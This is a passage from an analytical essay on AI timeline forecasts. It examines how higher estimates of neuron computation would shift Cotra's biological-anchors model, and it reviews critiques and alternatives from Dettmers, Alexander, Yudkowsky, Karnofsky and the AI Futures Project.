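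The compute needed to run such a model is therefore a poor guide to its number of parameters. At human reading speed, about five tokens per second, Kimi K2 does roughly 3e11 FLOP per subjective second, or 0.3 FLOP per parameter, a hundredth of the ratio in Cotra's model. Developers have also put more of their compute into reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps, which lengthens the average horizon. It is hard to tell from outside by how much, because the leading companies rarely publish the figures.

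Her assumption about the size of the model has held up less well than her assumption about data. She estimated that a mouse's brain runs on about 1e12 FLOP/s, three times as much as Kimi K2 uses at reading speed, yet Kimi K2 writes working computer programs. This comparison somewhat overstates Kimi K2's efficiency, because a model may write thousands of words of intermediate reasoning to solve a problem that a person solves in a minute, and because Kimi K2 cannot do much of what a mouse does. Still, the comparison suggests that useful language models need far less than 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. A developer planning a model ten times the size of Kimi K2 can apply the data rule directly to that model, and a new finding about dendrites would not change the result.

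## How many years a higher neuron estimate adds to a forecast

A higher estimate of the running cost *F* delays a forecast date by raising *C*, the training compute required. If *C* rises by a factor *r* and effective compute grows *G*-fold every year, the delay in years is

$$\Delta T = \frac{\log_{10} r}{\log_{10} G}$$

The starting year and the compute affordable in that year cancel out, so a forecaster can calculate the delay without knowing when advanced AI will arrive or how much compute it needs.

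### From orders of magnitude to years

The largest increase worth testing is from Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s to the 2e21 that the seven-layer network implies for a whole brain, a factor of two million, or 6.3 orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an extended version of her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year (0.56 orders of magnitude), but that Epoch AI's data show 10.7-fold growth (1.03 orders of magnitude). If *C* is proportional to *F*, the delay is about 11 years at the expected rate (6.3 / 0.56) and about 6 years at the measured rate (6.3 / 1.03).

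The figure of 3.6 is probably too high for the later years of Cotra's forecast. Her assumptions for the period after 2025 combine to about 2.5-fold. Astral Codex Ten relies on John Crox's check of Davidson's model, which also gives about 2.5-fold. At that rate the same jump takes 16 years.

The table also includes a smaller, thousandfold rise in *F* and two cases in which growth slows. In both cases, developers stop increasing what they spend on a training run, while the price of compute keeps halving every 2.5 years.

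| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay if *F* rises 1,000-fold | Delay if *F* rises two-million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold (Epoch AI's measurement) | 3 years | 6 years |
| 4-fold (spending flat, algorithms still improve threefold a year) | 5 years | 10 years |
| 3.6-fold (Cotra and Davidson, as Astral Codex Ten reports them) | 5 years | 11 years |
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025) | 8 years | 16 years |
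| 1.7-fold (spending flat, algorithms improve only 30% a year) | 13 years | 27 years |

The Branch-ELM model of the rat neuron puts the cortex at 3e17 FLOP/s, 300 times Carlsmith's central figure. That adds about two and a half years to the forecast at the growth rate Epoch AI estimates.

Constant growth is a strong assumption. To cover 6.3 orders of magnitude in six years, physical compute has to rise about 2,500-fold while algorithms become about 800 times more efficient. Cheaper chips would provide perhaps a factor of five of the increase in physical compute. Unless training runs also get longer, spending has to rise roughly 460-fold to provide the rest, so a developer who spends $1 billion on a run at the start would spend $460 billion at the end. Crox expected physical compute to keep growing at its present rate only until around 2030, because after that each leading company would have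 to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

The delay therefore depends on how fast compute grows after the original forecast date, when developers would be collecting the extra compute. If growth is fast until 2032 and slow afterwards, a forecast of 2032 becomes later by the number of years in the slow rows of the table. A two-million-fold rise would add at least about six years to a forecast of this kind.

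The assumption that *C* is proportional to *F* does less damage. Three of Cotra's anchors depend on *F* more steeply, with a power of 1.8, which turns 6.3 orders of magnitude into 11.3. But she also thought that 1e41 FLOP, the figure for evolution, was very probably enough. Her medium-horizon anchor starts at 3e34, so it can rise by only 6.5 orders of magnitude before it reaches that ceiling. The delay is then 12 years at 3.6-fold growth or 6 at 10.7-fold, almost the same as with simple proportion. The short-horizon anchor has more room below the ceiling and moves by 18 or 10 years. The long-horizon anchor, at 1e38, moves by only 5 or 3. (All this assumes that the finding concerns only human neurons.)

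Hardly any experiment would justify replacing 1e15 with 2e21 outright. If a new result about dendrites persuades a forecaster to move five percentage points of probability from the lower figure to the higher one, the average date moves later by 5% of the delay that full replacement would cause. That is about seven months at 3.6-fold annual growth and four months at 10.7-fold.

### Dettmers's wait until 2078

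Tim Dettmers's 2015 forecast uses the full increase, putting the brain at about 1e21 FLOP/s. He argued that dendritic spikes make a single neuron similar to a small convolutional network (the kind that was then best at recognising images), and that older estimates such as Kurzweil's had left this computation out.

The fastest supercomputer of 2013 reached 5.8e14 FLOP/s on a benchmark chosen to resemble practical work, so Dettmers's estimate of the brain's compute was 21 doublings away. At about one doubling a year, the fastest pace he considered, a machine would match the brain in 2037. At the average pace of the previous sixty years, 1.8 years per doubling, it would do so in 2053. He thought 2078 was more realistic, because the speed of the links between computers was doubling only every three years and, in his view, would soon be the bottleneck.

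If he had used 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain, the same supercomputer would have been less than one doubling short, and the wait would have been under three years even at his slowest pace. His higher brain estimate therefore accounts for nearly all of the sixty-year wait.

Like Moravec, Dettmers estimated when a computer could run at the brain's speed. He left out the compute needed for training, which makes his date too early. He also didn't account for better algorithms, which makes it too late, and he called it naive to expect algorithms that beat the brain's. His doubts about hardware growth now look mistaken. By 2025 the theoretical speed of xAI's Colossus cluster was about a tenth of his estimate for the brain, though the cluster would have scored much lower on the benchmark he used.

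### Where Cotra's forecast went wrong

In a February 2026 review, Scott Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close. They made a smaller error by leaving out the lengthening of training runs, and a large one by expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year when they improved by about 200%. On Alexander's figures, the algorithm error explains about three quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

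Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 classifier. The newest needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years, because researchers can aim directly at an image benchmark but not at a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

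Even without her adjustment, halving every 16 months is only a 68% improvement a year. The rest of the error came from the choice of task, because matching a 2012 classifier was easy by 2019. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

Alexander also reports that the choice of anchors made little difference. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, so keeping only the middle one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the forecast. He adds that the differences between horizons were small compared with the gap to cross, which was about twelve orders of magnitude.

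That last remark goes too far. The medians of the short and long horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is 13 years at 3.6-fold growth. The requirement also mattered in Crox's calculation. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but in Crox's account the new growth figures alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, because he judged that the systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research. With both changes the model gave late 2028, and he settled on 2030 after allowing for slower growth. Cutting *C* by 3.7 orders of magnitude therefore moved the model's date about six years earlier.

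### Averaging guesses that share a flaw

One reply to Alexander on LessWrong rejects the defence that the extreme anchors cancel out. Its example is a prime minister whose chief economist forecasts 2.5% growth. The bottom of the economist's range depends on the return of Christ, and the top on aliens arriving with new technology. The two extremes may cancel out, but the prime minister should still doubt the 2.5%, because the same person produced it by the same method.

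Averaging reduces noise when several sound methods measure the same thing, and it can express uncertainty about which of several possibilities is true. Rough estimates can also be useful despite many small errors. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about five. But a single guess with no connection to reality makes the product useless, and averaging the result with other estimates makes the problem harder to see.

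This is a good argument against trusting Cotra's median because it is an average. It doesn't show that the middle anchor is wrong, since that anchor depends partly on a rule about model size and training data that later experiments supported. But the anchor's horizon length is still a guess.

Cotra's weights spread the risk that any one hypothesis is wrong, but five of the anchors, which together hold 80% of the weight, use the same *F*. An error in *F* shifts all five in the same direction, so changing the weights among them cannot cancel it.

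### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the forecast should not use the brain figure at all. He makes his case in a December 2021 essay, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review *Biological Anchors*. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects advanced AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People see that this comparison is useless because they know how differently bodies and chips use energy. He argues that brains and machines use computation just as differently, and that comparing their FLOP/s looks better only because nobody knows how either turns computation into intelligence.

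If he is right, a discovery about dendrites has no effect on the date, in either direction.

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved systematically as it used more power, not counting wasted power. AI would have to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power use, and begin to succeed at vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the human brain's. There would also have to be no better measure. He thought computation met these conditions.

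The comparison with animals is the weak part of his reply. In her report, Cotra judged one of DeepMind's StarCraft systems to be about equal to a honeybee in both compute and impressiveness, and Alexander asked what the two were supposed to be equally impressive at.

If one accepts the comparison and uses animals to set the scale of a forecast, a discovery about neurons adds years only if it is specific to human neurons or to large-brained animals. Suppose all neurons, including the bee's, turn out to need a million times more arithmetic than Cotra assumed. The StarCraft system would still match the bee, but with a millionth of the bee's compute. The same saving should apply to a system that matches a person, so *C* would not change.

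Yudkowsky's other argument concerns the growth term. Cotra's model treats better algorithms as a substitute for more compute at a fixed rate, and Yudkowsky applied this assumption to the past. If algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, they improved about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021, so it should have been possible to reproduce any 2021 result with only the methods of 2006 and fifty times the compute. He found this absurd. He expected advanced AI to come from a method that uses compute in a different way, and probably sooner than Cotra forecast.

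Paul Christiano compared chess programs to see how software and compute trade off in practice. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, but the old programs could not have reached the 2015 level with any amount of hardware. In the LessWrong discussion, Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm has a range within which more compute helps, and that newer algorithms mostly extend that range.

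This makes the conversion into years less reliable for large jumps. The six-year figure depends on an 800-fold gain from algorithms that researchers have yet to find, and nobody can check in advance how much compute that gain would require. The fixed rate is much safer for a jump of one or two orders of magnitude.

Critics still disagree about whether the shift that Yudkowsky expected has happened. Alexander said in 2026 that it had not. The LessWrong reply cites models that reason at length before they answer, which let developers improve results without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. A commenter objected that such reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace larger training runs for long.

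### Bounds instead of dates

In a fuller defence, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky argued that the anchors were never meant to pick out a year, and he conceded a good deal to the critics. He doubted that anyone would build transformative AI by brute trial and error on long tasks, as the model imagines. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become broader. He also admitted that the model treats compute as the only obstacle, when developers might struggle to find training data or to set up tasks for a system to practise on.

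He still thought the model could show which forecasts would be hard to defend:

| By | His own probability of transformative AI | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two in three | one in three to 90% |

The figures for 2060 and 2100 reflect how abundant compute would be by then. On Cotra's trends, a developer could afford training runs by 2060 about as large as anyone could imagine needing, for models ten times the size of a human brain. By 2100 it could afford to repeat all the computation of evolution.

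Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on the same dispute, argued that developers will match the brain when they reach its compute if evolution found the best algorithm, and earlier if it found a poor one. The estimate of the brain's compute therefore gives a latest date, provided that researchers keep finding good algorithms for the compute they have. This seems the best use of the anchors, and on this reading a higher estimate of neuron complexity makes the latest date later but doesn't change the expected date.

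A two-million-fold rise in *F* would weaken Karnofsky's case for 2060 considerably. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the affordable runs he had in mind would come about 16 years later, and Cotra's limits on spending would delay them further. The bound for 2100 would be affected less, because it depends on the total compute of evolution, to which human neurons add little.

His ceiling of 50% by 2036 was also based partly on compute. If long-horizon tasks mattered, he found it hard to imagine that developers would have enough compute for the training runs by then, and a higher *F* would strengthen that doubt. He also thought fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right training data and environments. The ceiling now looks less secure than his other bounds. Alexander notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the median forecast of 2026.

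### Forecasts that leave the brain out

Some forecasters now get *C* from the record of AI systems. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, describes the change in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group thinks that brain-based forecasts, such as those by Moravec, Kurzweil and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, have a surprisingly good record. But it believes that by 2025 AI systems' benchmark performance had become better evidence than any comparison with the brain.

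The model starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the system completes half the time. (This is different from Cotra's horizon, which describes how much experience a training example contains.) The forecast then proceeds in steps:

1. Extend the trend in time horizons into the future.
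2. Guess the horizon at which a system could replace a company's whole coding staff, a milestone the group calls the Automated Coder.
3. Translate that point on the trend into the effective compute required.
4. Adjust for slower growth in compute and labour, for AI systems speeding up research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon gets easier.

Cotra's method calculates the date from a biological estimate of *C*, whereas this one calculates *C* from the date a trend implies. If the trend reaches the milestone in four years and effective compute grows tenfold a year, *C* must be about four orders of magnitude above today's effective compute.

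The group's guesses about when the Automated Coder will arrive still cover a wide range. Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, gave a median of mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it arrives by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2085.

The estimate now uses two more kinds of evidence, one of which is how much AI speeds up coders. In April, a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said that a solid trend in this speed-up would be significantly better evidence than the METR trend. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had begun using the speed-up, which they call uplift, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. If a coder with AI works 1.5 times as fast, the part due to AI is 0.5, and they model that part as growing roughly exponentially until coding is close to fully automatic.

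The group also extrapolates from revenue. In the 2025 version of this argument, they started with the leading AI companies' combined revenue of about $20 billion a year, assumed it would keep growing about fourfold annually, and projected that it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. They admitted that this was somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off, and that nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate advanced AI.

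None of these steps uses a value for *F*, so a new estimate of what neurons compute adds no years to the forecast. The group does keep Cotra's idea of effective compute and still assumes that AI improves as effective compute grows. That assumption is about machines, although brain-based forecasts made it popular.

Davidson's model relies more on biology. It originally took its compute requirement from Cotra's anchors, as does GATE, a later model from Epoch AI that gives 2034 with its median settings. Crox replaced that requirement with one based on how much research AI systems could already automate, but he kept Davidson's estimate that automating all tasks takes about six orders of magnitude more compute than automating 1% of them. One of the seven considerations behind that estimate is how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. This is a comparison between brains, so it would not change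 if every neuron turned out to be ten times harder to reproduce.
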